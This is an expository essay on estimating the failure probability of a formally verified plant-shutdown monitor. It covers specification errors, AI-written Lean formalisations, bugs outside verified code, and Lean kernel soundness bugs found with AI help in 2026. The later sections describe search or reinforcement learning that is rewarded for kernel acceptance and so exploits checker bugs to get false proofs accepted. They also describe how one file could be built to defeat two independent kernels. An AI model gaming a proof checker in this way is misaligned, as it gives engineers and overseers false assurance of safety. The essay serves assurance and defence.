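The opposite error happened on American Airlines Flight 903 in 1997. A monitor treated any roll rate above 40 degrees per second as impossible and took it as a sign that a data connection had failed. The aircraft was stalling and did roll that fast, which triggered an automatic reset that blanked the pilots' instruments while they were trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby argue that the match between a stand-in and the real event varies from one demand to the next, so assessors should measure it as a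 reliability and not include it in the probability of imperfection. If one dangerous overheating in a thousand produces no high temperature reading, the monitor will miss it, however good its proof is.

### From a share of failures to a probability

HSE's 44% is the chance that the specification was the main cause, given that an incident happened. An assessor instead needs the chance that a specification is wrong, given how engineers wrote and checked it. The 44% is compatible with almost any error rate among specifications unless the assessor also knows how many specifications there were, including those that never caused trouble.

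Suppose that N comparable systems were in service, and that a wrong specification has a probability d of causing an incident that gets into the records. Then

P(specification wrong) ≈ incidents due to specifications ÷ (N × d).

HSE's review gives the numerator, 15 incidents, but not N or d. The assessor can at least reason about d. By Bertolino and Strigini's figures, a reactor protection system that fails on one demand in a thousand has a 94% chance of running for 30 years without a failure. If a wrong specification causes those failures, the mistake has only about a 6% chance of being revealed by a failure in that time.

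For every wrong specification that caused an incident, about sixteen others would have gone unnoticed. With invented values for N, the same 15 incidents give very different answers:

| Systems in service (N) | Chance that a wrong specification causes a recorded incident (d) | Implied chance that a specification is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6% | 25% |
| 10,000 | 6% | 2.5% |
| 10,000 | 60% | 0.25% |
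| 100,000 | 60% | 0.025% |

The results differ by a factor of a thousand, and the 44% is the same in every row.

The share of failures caused by specifications can also rise without specifications getting worse. If 44 of 100 failures come from specifications and formal verification prevents the other 56, specifications then account for 100% of failures, even though engineers write them as well as before. Likewise, the 3% figure for bugs in fatal accidents may be low as much because engineers coded carefully as because the requirements were poor.

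Lutz and Mikulski describe 18 critical in-flight anomalies on seven spacecraft, an average of more than two each, that led to new requirements in software or in procedures. Some of the spacecraft may have had none, but for systems this complex, the chance that the requirements are incomplete looks much closer to 1 than to 10⁻⁴. A monitor that reads three sensors has far fewer requirements to miss, but it is unknown how much this lowers the chance, because nobody in these studies followed a large group of small monitors and recorded which specifications later turned out to be wrong. The National Research Council's committee found the failure data too incomplete and unreliable even to answer more basic questions, such as whether software was becoming more dependable.

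The doubt about the plant's real needs therefore has no measured value. It belongs mostly in the common-cause doubt, C.

### Formal statements that mean something else

Mistakes in the formula are easier to count, because researchers can check every specification or theorem in a batch. The little evidence on human authors is discouraging. Rushby mentions a set of specifications, some of industrial significance, in Z, a mathematical notation that engineers often wrote by hand without running it through any tool. When people later analysed these specifications by machine, they found flaws in most of them. Rushby gives no number, but "most" means an error rate above 50%, which is more than 5,000 times the 10⁻⁴ that Rushby considers achievable after thorough checking.

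AI systems now write many formal statements, often in the language of Lean, a program for writing and checking proofs. A statement *compiles* in Lean if it is well formed, whether or not it means what its author intended. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives three Lean versions, all of which compile, of the textbook theorem that every continuous function on a compact set (roughly, one that is closed and bounded) attains its maximum. One omits the condition that the set is not empty, which makes it false. Another reverses "there exists" and "for every", so it means only that for each point there is some point where the function is at least as large. This is trivially true, since the two points can be the same, so Lean accepts a proof of it even though it is not the textbook theorem.

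*Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors in translations of 227 statements from university textbooks. The study accepted a translation if it compiled and two AI judges each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. It tested an agent that used GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, and could search Lean's library and retry after error messages. The agent produced compiling translations for 87.2% of the statements and accepted translations for only 57.7%. Human reviewers checked every compiling translation that the judges had rejected and confirmed 54 as real errors, or 27% of all compiling translations. An expert found three more errors among 70 accepted translations.

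Two later models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, worked without any tools, and about 95% of their translations compiled. An AI-run review found one real error among GPT-6 Astra's compiling translations (0.5%) and three among Claude Opus 5.5's (1.4%). These are lower bounds, because the review covered only translations that a judge had already rejected. Claude Opus 5.5 also did some of the reviewing, including of its own translations, and both models may have seen the textbooks in training. Even so, both did far better than the older agent.

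Even 0.5% is fifty times Rushby's 10⁻⁴. The comparison is a little unfair, because Rushby assumes that engineers have challenged the statement thoroughly, and these translations were first drafts. But 227 statements are too few to support 10⁻⁴ anyway, since that takes about 30,000 trials without an error.

Errors appear to be more common after many rounds of repair. When Zhang and colleagues let the GPT-5.2 model retry after compiler errors, with no other tools, the number of acceptable translations rose from 45 to 127, but the number that compiled and failed the judges also rose, from 9 to 76. Repeated repair can turn an invalid statement into a valid one with the wrong meaning. Across all the versions of the agent with compiler feedback, 83% of runs that took one or two steps ended in an acceptable translation, compared with 11.5% of runs that took 19 to 24 steps. An assessor who has the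 logs could treat a long repair history as a warning.

Translation is also less reliable when the original contains a mistake. *LeanSide* (2026) describes a system that checks students' proofs by translating each step into Lean. Experts judged that it had misrepresented 18 of 1,038 correct steps (about 2%) and 22 of 117 incorrect ones (about 19%). In twelve cases, a small slip by the student kept the translation from compiling, and the system corrected the slip without being told to. Safety engineers formalise written requirements partly to find contradictions in them, and a tool that silently corrected a contradiction would hide it.

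Outside benchmarks, people can overestimate what a formal statement covers. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, examines a large release of mathematical results by OpenAI. For about 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did, so this figure does not measure how often theorems are mistranslated. But anyone who assumed that the Lean code covered the main theorem would have been wrong for about one result in eight.

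### Challenging a specification

Most methods for finding these mistakes start from something people already believe about the system. For example, Rushby's method is to try to prove what ought to follow from a specification. This would catch the formula that requires three high readings instead of two. The engineers might try to prove that two readings of 400 degrees are always enough. The proof would fail, and a search for counterexamples would return readings of 400, 400 and 300.

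They should also try to prove that a deliberately broken monitor, such as one that never cuts the power, meets the specification. If the proof succeeds, the specification is too weak. This check matters because weak specifications are harder to notice than impossible ones. *miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) re-examined a standard set of formal mathematics problems and found 16 that could not be proved as written, because of errors such as missing brackets, and many that were easier than the originals. A prover gets full credit for solving an easier version, so a successful proof does not expose the error.

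Some specifications are executable, meaning a computer can run them on sample inputs. The engineers can feed in recorded temperatures from past incidents and ask plant operators whether the shutdowns happen at the right times. Running the rule from Flight 903 on data from a stalling aircraft would have exposed the problem with the roll limit, but someone would have had to think of trying a stall. None of these methods reliably finds a requirement that nobody has thought of.

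Surprises in testing can help reveal mistaken requirements. Lutz and Mikulski found 64 test reports that rover engineers had closed without fixing anything. In 26 of them, the software had behaved as required but had confused the testers in a way that might happen again in flight. They recommend investigating such reports. A tester who expects a monitor to shut down a plant, but sees that the requirements tell it not to, may have found a mistake in the requirements.

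Engineers can also have two people formalise the same requirement separately, then try to prove the results equivalent. Zhang and colleagues did this with AI translations that had passed their judges. Automated provers established equivalence for 113 of 183 pairs, including 67 of the 137 pairs that differed in form. The provers could not resolve the other 70 pairs, which may still be equivalent. Even equivalent formalisations can be wrong, because both people may have misread the requirement in the same way. Zhang and colleagues warn that different AI models tend to make related errors, so agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it seems.

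A difficult proof can itself be evidence that the theorem was stated correctly. The Xena post discusses a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, an enormous theorem whose formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The post's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all of them carefully, and considered the proof's existence by far the strongest evidence that the statement was right, because a garbled version of a deep theorem would probably be false and so impossible to prove. This helps much less with the shutdown monitor, because its programmers wrote the code to satisfy the specification. If the formula wrongly requires three high readings, the code will too, and the proof will still succeed.

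Rushby gives no figures for how many mistakes such challenges catch. The best available measurement is of AI review. Zhang and colleagues gave their two-stage review 57 translations that most human reviewers had judged unfaithful, and it identified 47 (82%). It also flagged 4 of the 12 that most reviewers had judged faithful, but Lean confirmed that two of those four were wrong. The human reviewers agreed with one another on only 70% to 75% of these translations, so their judgments are an imperfect standard.

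If drafts contain errors at the rates found for the two newer models, one such review would leave between about 0.09% and 0.25% of statements wrong. Three reviews would bring the figure below 10⁻⁴, but only if each were equally likely to catch the errors that the others had missed. That is unlikely, because some errors are harder to see than others. If no reviewer notices a tenth of the errors, then no number of reviews can reduce a draft error rate of 1.4% below 0.14%.

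The measured evidence supports a probability nearer 10⁻³ than 10⁻⁴ that the formal statement is wrong, although the measurements come from textbook mathematics, and a short formula about three temperatures may be easier to get right. A lower figure depends on the engineers' own challenges, whose catch rate the assessor has to judge. With 10⁻³ in place of Rushby's figure, the monitor's probability of imperfection is about 1.1 × 10⁻³. Multiplying this by the controller's 10⁻³ gives 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, which is eleven times the plant's target before the assessor adds any doubt about the requirements.

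## Estimating the chance that the running system departs from the verified model

Even if the specification is right, the plant depends on a physical monitor that may differ from the verified model. The proof may cover the shutdown logic but leave out the compiler, the code that fetches the sensor readings, and the sensors themselves. Rushby suggests a probability of 10⁻⁴ for such gaps if engineers test thoroughly. Several teams have since searched verified software for faults, and they learned much more about where the gaps are than about how likely they are.

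### What one proof takes for granted

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers proved that its C code meets a specification, and on some processors they extended the proof to the machine code. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the conditions under which the proofs apply:

| Assumption | Example of how it could fail |
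|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code are correct | A mistake in the code that enters or leaves the kernel |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code work | The kernel starts in a state that the proof does not cover |
| The hardware behaves as modelled | A cosmic ray changes a value in memory |
| The kernel manages the processor's caches correctly | The processor uses out-of-date data |
| Memory behaves normally while the kernel runs | The developers overlooked a condition needed to ensure this |
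| Devices that write directly to memory are absent or well behaved | A device overwrites the kernel |
| The model includes every channel that could leak information (confidentiality proof only) | Secrets leak through timing |

The developers know that the last assumption is false, so their confidentiality proof holds only for the channels in the model. They also ask readers to trust that they found every condition in the fifth row, because the proof checker can't detect a missing one. The list omits the compiler for processors where an automatic tool checks its output against the C code.

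An assessor can check how each item on such a list applies to the monitor. If the monitor ran on seL4 and its sensor card wrote readings directly into memory, the proof would hold for the running system only if someone had also verified the card's driver.

The proofs for the assembly code in mlkem-native, an encryption library designed to resist quantum computers, apply only to particular sequences of bytes. Users assemble the code themselves, and there is no systematic check that they get the same bytes. The bytes can differ because some assemblers swap the operands of an instruction to save space.

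Engineers sometimes have to rewrite a program before they can verify it. In *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers*, Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach (2026) could not translate one production function into Lean, so they wrote and verified a simpler version. They describe the two versions as equivalent, but the proof covers only the simpler one.

### What the bug hunts found

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues spent more than eight months reading and testing three research systems that keep copies of data on several machines (*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, 2017). They found 16 bugs, none of them in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which are the hardest part to get right. Eleven were in or around the "shim layer", the thin layer of unverified code that connects a verified program to the network and the disk. Two were in specifications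 and three in the tools around the proof checkers.

The shim bugs came from ordinary misunderstandings. One server was written on the assumption that a single network read always returns a whole request, and it crashed when a read returned only part of one. It also erased its old saved state before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Nine of the eleven shim bugs made servers crash or hang. The system with the least unverified code had no shim bugs.

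One of the eleven bugs crashed code generated from a verified program. When one machine fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a function on another machine ran out of stack memory. The proof was still valid because the model had no limit on memory.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, wrote a program that generates random C programs. They compiled each one with several compilers and looked for differences in the results. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs in 11 compilers. One of these was CompCert, which has a machine-checked proof that its main translation steps preserve a program's meaning. They found six bugs in CompCert that silently produced wrong code, all in the unverified front end. Two more bugs arose because the formal model of the PowerPC processor omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction, though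 the assembler caught the resulting errors. CompCert was the only compiler in which they found no bugs in the optimisation stages. By early 2011, about six CPU-years of testing had found no wrong-code errors in its development version.

AI agents wrote lean-zip, a file-compression program, and proved in Lean that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me) describes an April 2026 test of the program. The tester removed the theorems and documentation so the AI agent looking for bugs would not know the code was verified. Over about 19 hours, the agent's 16 *fuzzers*, which feed a program altered and malformed inputs, completed 105,823,818 runs.

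No memory errors were found in the verified code, but two bugs were found outside it. One was in the unverified code that reads archive files. A 156-byte file gave the size of its contents as several exabytes, and the code used that figure without checking it, so the program ran out of memory. The other was in Lean's runtime, which every compiled Lean program relies on. When a program requested a block of memory of nearly the largest possible size, the runtime added 24 bytes for bookkeeping, and the total wrapped round to a small number. The runtime then allocated about 23 bytes and could write far more data than they could hold. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time.

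### A dispute over verified cryptography

*The strengths and limits of formal verification* (Bhargavan, 2026) gives a developer's account of HACL*, a cryptographic library used in Firefox and Linux. Its developers generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly from verified source code and add 1,800 lines of unverified C, just over 1% of the total. In nine years they found mistakes in the specifications twice, but users found bugs in the unverified C more often.

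Bhargavan also works on a newer library, libcrux, and wrote in February 2026 that nobody had yet found a bug in its verified code. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and a related library. Nine were in unverified code, including one that caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The other four were in what Kobeissi calls verified specification and proof code, such as a wrong constant in a specification and a false proof.

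The two accounts are partly about different things. A specification can contain the wrong constant while the program that users run has the right one. A proof that the two match can't then be sound, so such mistakes undermine the evidence even when the program runs correctly. *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) criticises the tool that translates libcrux's Rust code for the prover, and identifies three kinds of mismatch between the code and its translation. Klaus and colleagues used the same tool, but only on simple functions for which they considered it reliable.

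*Cross-checking the post-quantum KEM behind the web* (2026) found nothing wrong with libcrux. It compared five implementations of one encryption standard, two of them partly verified, over about 181 million calls and found no disagreements. The three unverified libraries did just as well, which is evidence that mature, heavily used code can be very good without a proof, but not that verification helped.

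### Why the counts give no failure rate

The verified parts held up well in most of these searches, and the faults were concentrated at the boundary. Fonseca and colleagues also reviewed a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems and found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each. They do not compare total bug counts, because the unverified systems are much larger and have far more users. Still, finding no protocol bugs in the verified systems after eight months of deliberate searching is good evidence that the proofs prevented such bugs.

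None of this gives the probability that a particular verified system is faulty. Researchers chose these few systems because they were interesting, and the searches differed in what they could detect. Fuzzers choose inputs to reach unusual parts of a program rather than to resemble real use, so the 105 million clean runs of lean-zip don't support a failure probability below about 3 × 10⁻⁸, as the same number of ordinary tests would. These fuzzers also looked for crashes and memory errors, so a run that returned the wrong data without causing either would probably have counted as clean.

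Rushby's 10⁻⁴ still seems ambitious on a rough calculation. The 16 bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were all in interface components, which were typically a few hundred lines long. If that means 300 lines in each of the three systems, there was about one bug per 56 lines. Fifty lines of similar code around the monitor would contain about one bug on average. The monitor's engineers should do better than the builders of research prototypes, and many bugs would not prevent a shutdown, but the engineers would have to do thousands of times better to reach 10⁻⁴.

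### Testing the boundary

Engineers can look for mismatches by running the same instructions in the formal processor model and on a real chip, then comparing the results. mlkem-native relies on tests of this kind, which use random instructions and register values. These tests cover only the chips in the test laboratory and don't reliably find design errors that appear under rare conditions.

Engineers can also test the verified system's surroundings. Fonseca and colleagues built a toolkit that duplicates and reorders network messages, interrupts disk writes and returns spurious errors. It detects 13 of the 16 bugs they found, but they built it after finding them, so it would probably catch a smaller share of new bugs. Rushby recommends generating tests from the most detailed formal description and running them on the actual equipment. He argues that a failure at that late stage casts doubt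 on the assurance of the whole system, because it means that something the engineers believed was false.

Engineers may be able to test a small monitor on every input. *Cross-checking the post-quantum KEM behind the web* includes one such exhaustive test. According to a comment in one library's rounding code, the code's division was not correct for all inputs. The tester ran all 19,767 relevant cases, and the final results were always right.

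Suppose that each of the monitor's three temperature readings is a 12-bit number, with 4,096 possible values. There are

4,096³ ≈ 6.9 × 10¹⁰

combinations. If the chip can evaluate a million combinations a second, testing all of them takes about 19 hours. This would come close to ruling out a compiler error in the basic two-out-of-three decision. It would not cover start-up, timing, or faults that depend on earlier readings, such as a counter that overflows after 200 days.

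After such a test and a careful review of the remaining boundary code, an assessor might put the chance of a harmful gap at 10⁻³. This estimate is a judgment that none of the bug counts can confirm. Adding 10⁻³ for the formal statement and 10⁻⁵ for the proof checker gives a probability of imperfection of about 2 × 10⁻³.

### Assumptions about use

Proofs also rest on assumptions about how people and other programs will use the system. *Pre-QED* (Lim, Tu and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem in OSS-Verify, a project by Anthropic and the company Theorem. The project's AI agent wrote machine-checked proofs for 239 existing test programs in 123 open-source libraries and found hundreds of bugs along the way. Each proof shows that one test program will not crash on any input smaller than 64 megabytes.

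A test program usually calls its library in one fixed way. Lim and colleagues constructed an example in which the test opens a file, reads from it once and closes it. When a program reads a second time, the library miscalculates how much data is left, so two 40-byte reads of a 64-byte file run 16 bytes past the end. The proof succeeds because the test never reads twice, but an ordinary user of the library would trigger the bug. Lim and colleagues propose replacing these tests with programs that can make any permitted sequence of calls. They have written such programs for 29 libraries, though proofs about these programs will be harder.

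The monitor's proof could have the same weakness if it assumes that operators switch the monitor on once and leave it running. If they pause it for maintenance, it could resume with an old temperature reading in memory. The engineers can test this by pausing and restarting the monitor at awkward moments. They can also log every restart to check whether operators restart it in ways the proof does not allow for.

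### Giving an assumption its own probability

Some assumptions stay true or false for as long as the system is installed. A chip design error that affects the monitor's code, for example, is present from the first day, so doubt about it belongs in the probability of imperfection. Other assumptions can hold on one demand and fail on the next, as when a sensor drifts or radiation flips a bit. The assessor should estimate how often these assumptions fail.

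Let a be the probability that an environment assumption is false on a randomly chosen demand, and q the probability that the monitor is imperfect even when the assumption holds. Then

P(monitor fails) ≤ q + a.

This is pessimistic because a false assumption does not always cause a failure. A sensor that reads two degrees low delays the shutdown only slightly, and one that reads high causes an unnecessary shutdown.

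The monitor's proof assumes that each sensor is accurate to within one degree. Suppose that technicians have compared sensors of this type with a reference thermometer 600 times, at random moments, and found six outside the range. The estimated chance that a given sensor is out of range is then 1%. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

The monitor acts when two of its three readings are too high, so it can tolerate one bad sensor. If the sensors go wrong independently, the chance that at least two are out of range together is about

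3 × 0.01² = 3 × 10⁻⁴.

But the sensors may share a cause of error, such as a technician who calibrates all three against the same faulty instrument. Suppose that a tenth of the 1% comes from causes that affect all three sensors at once. Then

a ≈ (0.1 × 0.01) + 3 × (0.9 × 0.01)² ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻³.

Most of the total now comes from the shared causes. The data are also limited. Six bad readings in 600 are compatible with a true rate of about 2%, which would raise *a* to about 3 × 10⁻³.

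The monitor can check part of this assumption while it runs. If all three sensors measure the same temperature to within one degree, no two readings can differ by more than two degrees. A larger difference means that at least one sensor is off by more than one degree. When the other two are accurate, this check catches any sensor that is off by more than three degrees, so technicians can replace it before a second one fails. The check misses sensors that drift together, because their readings still agree. Detecting shared drift requires a different kind of measurement, such as pressure, or regular comparison with an independent reference.

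The engineers also have to decide what the monitor does when the check fails. Cutting the power is usually safe in this plant. On Flight 903, the automatic response to an "impossible" reading blanked the pilots' instruments during a stall.

With q at 2 × 10⁻³ and a at 1.2 × 10⁻³, the bound on the monitor's chance of failure is 3.2 × 10⁻³. If the controller has its own sensors and these fail independently of the monitor's, the assessor can provisionally multiply this bound by the controller's 10⁻³ to get 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, which is 32 times the plant's target. If both systems read the same three sensors, a shared sensor error can disable both at once. The assessor then can't multiply the 1.2 × 10⁻³ by the controller's 10⁻³, and that term alone is 12,000 times the target.

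## Estimating the chance that the checker accepted a false proof

The last item in the monitor's sum is the chance that the proof checker accepted an invalid proof. Rushby put this at 10⁻⁵ or less, provided the engineers use a trusted or verified checker, or several different ones. In 2026, AI systems found bugs in widely used checkers far faster than people had before, and they also wrote many of the proofs those checkers accepted. How the proof was produced matters more to the assessor than how many bugs the checker has.

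### How a kernel limits what people have to trust

Lean is a *proof assistant*, as are Rocq (known as Coq until 2025) and Isabelle. Most of a proof assistant's code searches for proofs or translates readable notation into logic. This code is large and changes often, so Lean's designers made sure nobody has to trust it. The code produces a *proof term*, a record of every step in the reasoning, and passes it to the kernel, a much smaller program that checks each step against fixed rules. A bug outside the kernel can stop a user from finishing a proof, but it can't turn a false statement into a theorem if the kernel rejects the bad term.

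Isabelle instead protects its kernel through its programming language, which can guarantee that only the kernel's functions create theorems (Paulson, 2026, *Why is it all in the kernel?*). Such a system doesn't need to store proof terms, but a stored proof term is useful to an assessor because a second program can check it again.

A *soundness bug* is a mistake that lets the kernel accept a proof of a false statement. Researchers usually demonstrate one by proving `False`, a proposition that should have no proof. Like contradictory assumptions, a proof of `False` can be used to prove any other statement, so someone could prove both that the monitor always cuts the power in time and that it never does.

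### Having a bug and using it

The kernel misleads the assessor only if it has an exploitable bug and the monitor's proof uses that bug:

P(false proof accepted) = P(bug exists) × P(proof uses it if it exists).

Engineers who make an honest mistake are very unlikely to hit a soundness bug, because most known bugs need a strange definition that reaches the kernel by an unusual route. A program that tries millions of candidate proofs and keeps whatever the kernel accepts is more likely to hit one, because if the theorem is false, it can succeed only by exploiting a bug. Reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding successful outputs, can produce the same behaviour when the reward is acceptance by the kernel.

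The Lean manual calls a proof "honest" if its author was trying to produce a valid proof, even if it contains mistakes, and "malicious" if it is designed to mislead people or exploit bugs. As a precaution, the manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious, though they may be valid.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the distinction matters. Suppose the kernel has a 90% chance of containing an exploitable bug, and the monitor's code violates its specification, so the theorem is false.

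| Attempt to prove the false theorem | Bug exists | Proof uses it | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest engineers who have overlooked the fault | 0.9 | 10⁻⁶ | 9 × 10⁻⁷ |
| A search rewarded for acceptance | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.81 |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 teams that each write a monitor, 100 of the monitors break their specifications, and the other 900 all get accepted proofs. If every team works honestly, about one accepted proof in ten million is for a broken monitor. If every team uses the search, 81 broken monitors also get accepted proofs, so 81 of the 981 accepted proofs (8%) are proofs of something false. Rushby's 10⁻⁵ would be a hundred times too high for the honest teams and about 8,000 times too low for the teams that use the search.

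The 8% also depends on how likely the code was to be correct before the proof started. A search may exploit a bug in the checker even when the theorem is true, perhaps because a real proof would take longer, but in that case the monitor still works. Thorough testing, or anything else that makes the code more likely to be correct beforehand, therefore makes a fraudulent proof less dangerous.

### The bugs of 2026

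People had been finding about one soundness bug a year in Rocq. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, an AI model from Anthropic, found seven proofs of `False` in Rocq in about 72 hours.

According to release notes from Lean (2026), Patrick Hulin found a kernel bug with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, and the developers released a fix on 22 July. To exploit the bug, an attacker needed a malicious *metaprogram*, code that runs inside Lean while Lean processes a file. Such an attacker already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted. The bug did not affect *comparator*, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs that may be dishonest. Comparator takes a trusted file that states the theorem and a separate file that contains the purported proof, and checks whether the second file proves that exact statement.

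Three days later, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will eventually reach 1. Lean's kernel accepted the disproof, and so did nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in a different programming language.

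Lean's creator, de Moura (2026), explains the bug in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. It concerned nested inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its values. The type is nested if its definition uses it inside another type, as when a tree's branches are a list of trees. Lean's kernel translated such definitions into a simpler form before checking them. If a definition had a parameter that none of its fields mentioned, the parameter disappeared in translation, and the kernel never checked what was in it. Kumar's file put a badly formed expression in such a parameter.

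Nanoda did check that expression, but an unrelated bug made it skip a type name in expressions that pick one field out of a record, and the file used such an expression. Jeremy Chen had already reported this bug, and nanoda's developers had fixed it a week before anyone reported Lean's, but Kumar had used a week-old version. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, although the AI model may have seen the earlier report.

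On 28 July, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of `False` and reported it. De Moura's team had a fix within an hour. Unlike Hulin's bug, this one could get a false proof past comparator, as the notes from Lean (2026) acknowledge. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in a public database of security flaws, lists every earlier version of Lean 4 as affected. An advisory from Openwall (2026), which quotes de Moura as saying "This is going to keep happening," compares the danger to an attack on a software supply chain, because developers can import a malicious library without knowing it. The monitor's engineers could therefore have a false proof without doing anything dishonest, if someone else had planted it in a library they used.

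Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then found several more mistakes in the kernel using an AI system specialised in security. The August release notes from Lean (2026) list twelve kernel changes since the previous version. Five fixed definite soundness bugs, a sixth fixed a possible one, and the rest corrected other mistakes or added precautions. Two of the five definite soundness bugs could get past comparator when no external kernel was in use.

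Another defect came to light later in August. The kernel stored pairs of expressions it had found to be equal. If it had stored A with B and B with C, it could treat A and C as equal, which Lean's rules do not always allow. It did this only when A and C had the same *hash*, a short number computed from an expression to speed up comparisons. An attacker could pad the expressions so that their hashes matched at one stage and differed at another. The kernel then produced different results for the same check, and the attacker could derive `False` from the conflict. Lean's *Test "rec-missing-ih"* and Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* each contain a proof of `False` that uses this defect, and version 4.33.0 of the official kernel accepted both.

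*A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Trail of Bits, 2026) describes a very short "proof" that appeared in September and that Lean marked as checked. Trail of Bits, a security company, found the underlying fault while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The fault was in a low-level function for cutting up text, not in the kernel. Lean users can settle a step in a proof by compiling and running a program, and anyone who relies on such a step has to trust the compiler and its supporting code as well as the kernel.

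### What the discovery rate measures

Someone found seven bugs in Rocq in three days in March, about 850 times the usual rate of one a year. The rate rose because they searched much harder, and the bugs had probably been there for some time.

The number of bugs found in a month depends on how many remain, how hard they are to find, and how much effort people spend looking. If people find few bugs in a decade, the kernel may be good, or few people may have tried to break it. A burst of discoveries lowers confidence in the earlier kernel but may raise confidence in the current one, because developers fix what people find. In an online discussion that RebelPotato started, one commenter distinguishes bugs that users run into by accident from bugs that only someone looking for flaws would find. An honest engineer needs to worry about the accidental kind. Most of the 2026 bugs were of the other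 kind, so they provide little evidence about how often an ordinary proof goes wrong.

The assessor could estimate how many bugs remain in the checker by comparing two independent searches of the same version. Suppose one team finds 8 bugs, another finds 6, and 4 are on both lists. The second team found 4 of the first team's 8, so it seems to find about half of the bugs. Its 6 bugs would then be about half of the total, which makes the total about 12. Together the teams have found 10 different bugs, so about 2 remain. If the lists had no bugs in common, the total could be very large.

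This method, which ecologists use to count animals, tends to underestimate the number of bugs in software because both teams find the easy bugs and miss the hard ones. The Lean searches are also hard to compare because the developers fixed bugs between one search and the next. Still, an assessor would learn more from two teams searching a frozen version than from any count of bugs per year.

### What a second kernel adds

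Checking the monitor's proof with a second kernel is an easy precaution. The engineers export the proof term and run the other kernel on it. A false proof then goes undetected only if both kernels accept it, which is less likely than one accepting it, unless they share a bug.

Experts disagreed about how well independent checking had worked. De Moura has said that independent kernels caught every earlier soundness bug in Lean. Two days after Gopinathan's report, Paulson wrote that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that the main kernel had passed. He compared storing proof terms to towing a spare car everywhere, then finding that it won't start when the first car breaks down.

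Both statements can be true if de Moura was talking about other kernels rejecting files that researchers wrote to demonstrate a bug, and Paulson was talking about catching a bad proof that someone had presented as genuine. Hardly anyone had presented such a proof before July, so a second kernel had little to catch. When someone did, the version of nanoda that Kumar used missed it.

Later evidence favours the second kernel. De Moura reports that nanoda caught every mistake that OpenAI's search found. In the two August tests, nanoda and another kernel, lean4lean, rejected the false proofs that the official kernel had accepted. Two lesser-known kernels, rpylean and nyaya, accepted one of the false proofs and rejected the other, so not every additional kernel would have caught both.

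In the Collatz case, Lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because its author had copied the official kernel's treatment of inductive types. Nanoda had an unrelated bug at the same time. Someone who knows that a proof must pass two kernels can look for a bug in each and build one file that exploits both. The assessor therefore can't multiply the two kernels' chances of failure as if the failures were independent accidents.

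Paulson favors smaller kernels. He thinks systems like Lean put too much in the kernel, including nested inductive types, when developers could construct the same features outside it from a few basic principles. He recommends HOL Light or HOL4, two proof assistants with very small kernels, to anyone whose main concern is soundness, or Candle, a formally verified version of HOL Light. Any of these makes sense for a small monitor if the engineers can choose their tools, though they may find fewer ready-made libraries and fewer colleagues who can review the work.

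### What a verified kernel still assumes

Since October 2026, Lean has come with four kernels besides the official one, and a single command checks a project with all of them. One is con-leche, which de Moura (2026) describes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* as the first Lean kernel both written in Lean and proved consistent. Claude models wrote the program and its proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner, a Lean developer.

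The proof interprets the statements con-leche accepts as claims about sets, in ordinary set theory, and shows that every accepted theorem becomes a true claim. Since `False` can't become a true claim, con-leche can never accept a proof of it. This rules out programming mistakes of the kind that Kumar and others exploited. It also addresses the deeper worry that Lean's logic might itself contain a contradiction.

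The guarantee has conditions:

- Set theory has to be consistent. Mathematicians have relied on it for a century, and an assessor can safely ignore this doubt.
- The official Lean kernel checked con-leche's own proof. If the official kernel has a bug, and if the AI-written proof used it, con-leche's guarantee is worthless.
- The proof is about con-leche's source code. The Lean compiler and its supporting code turn this into a running program, and both can have faults. The memory bug that a tester found while examining lean-zip was in this supporting code.
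- The exported file has to contain the theorem that the engineers meant to check.

Breitner addressed the third condition by using AI to translate con-leche into a kernel named con-ron, written in the programming language Rust, and then proving that con-ron follows the same checking procedure. The two kernels use different compilers, so a compiler fault that affected con-leche would be unlikely to affect con-ron in the same way. Lean's combined check also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if its memory becomes corrupted, instead of continuing with a wrong answer.

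The circularity in the second condition is less serious than it sounds, because it matters only if con-leche's proof exploits a bug in the official kernel and con-leche itself has a soundness bug that the fraudulent proof concealed. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) says that he has seen no AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean unless someone asked it to. The apparent exceptions were publicity stunts. When Alpöge published an AI-written Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November, people turned to con-leche to check it.

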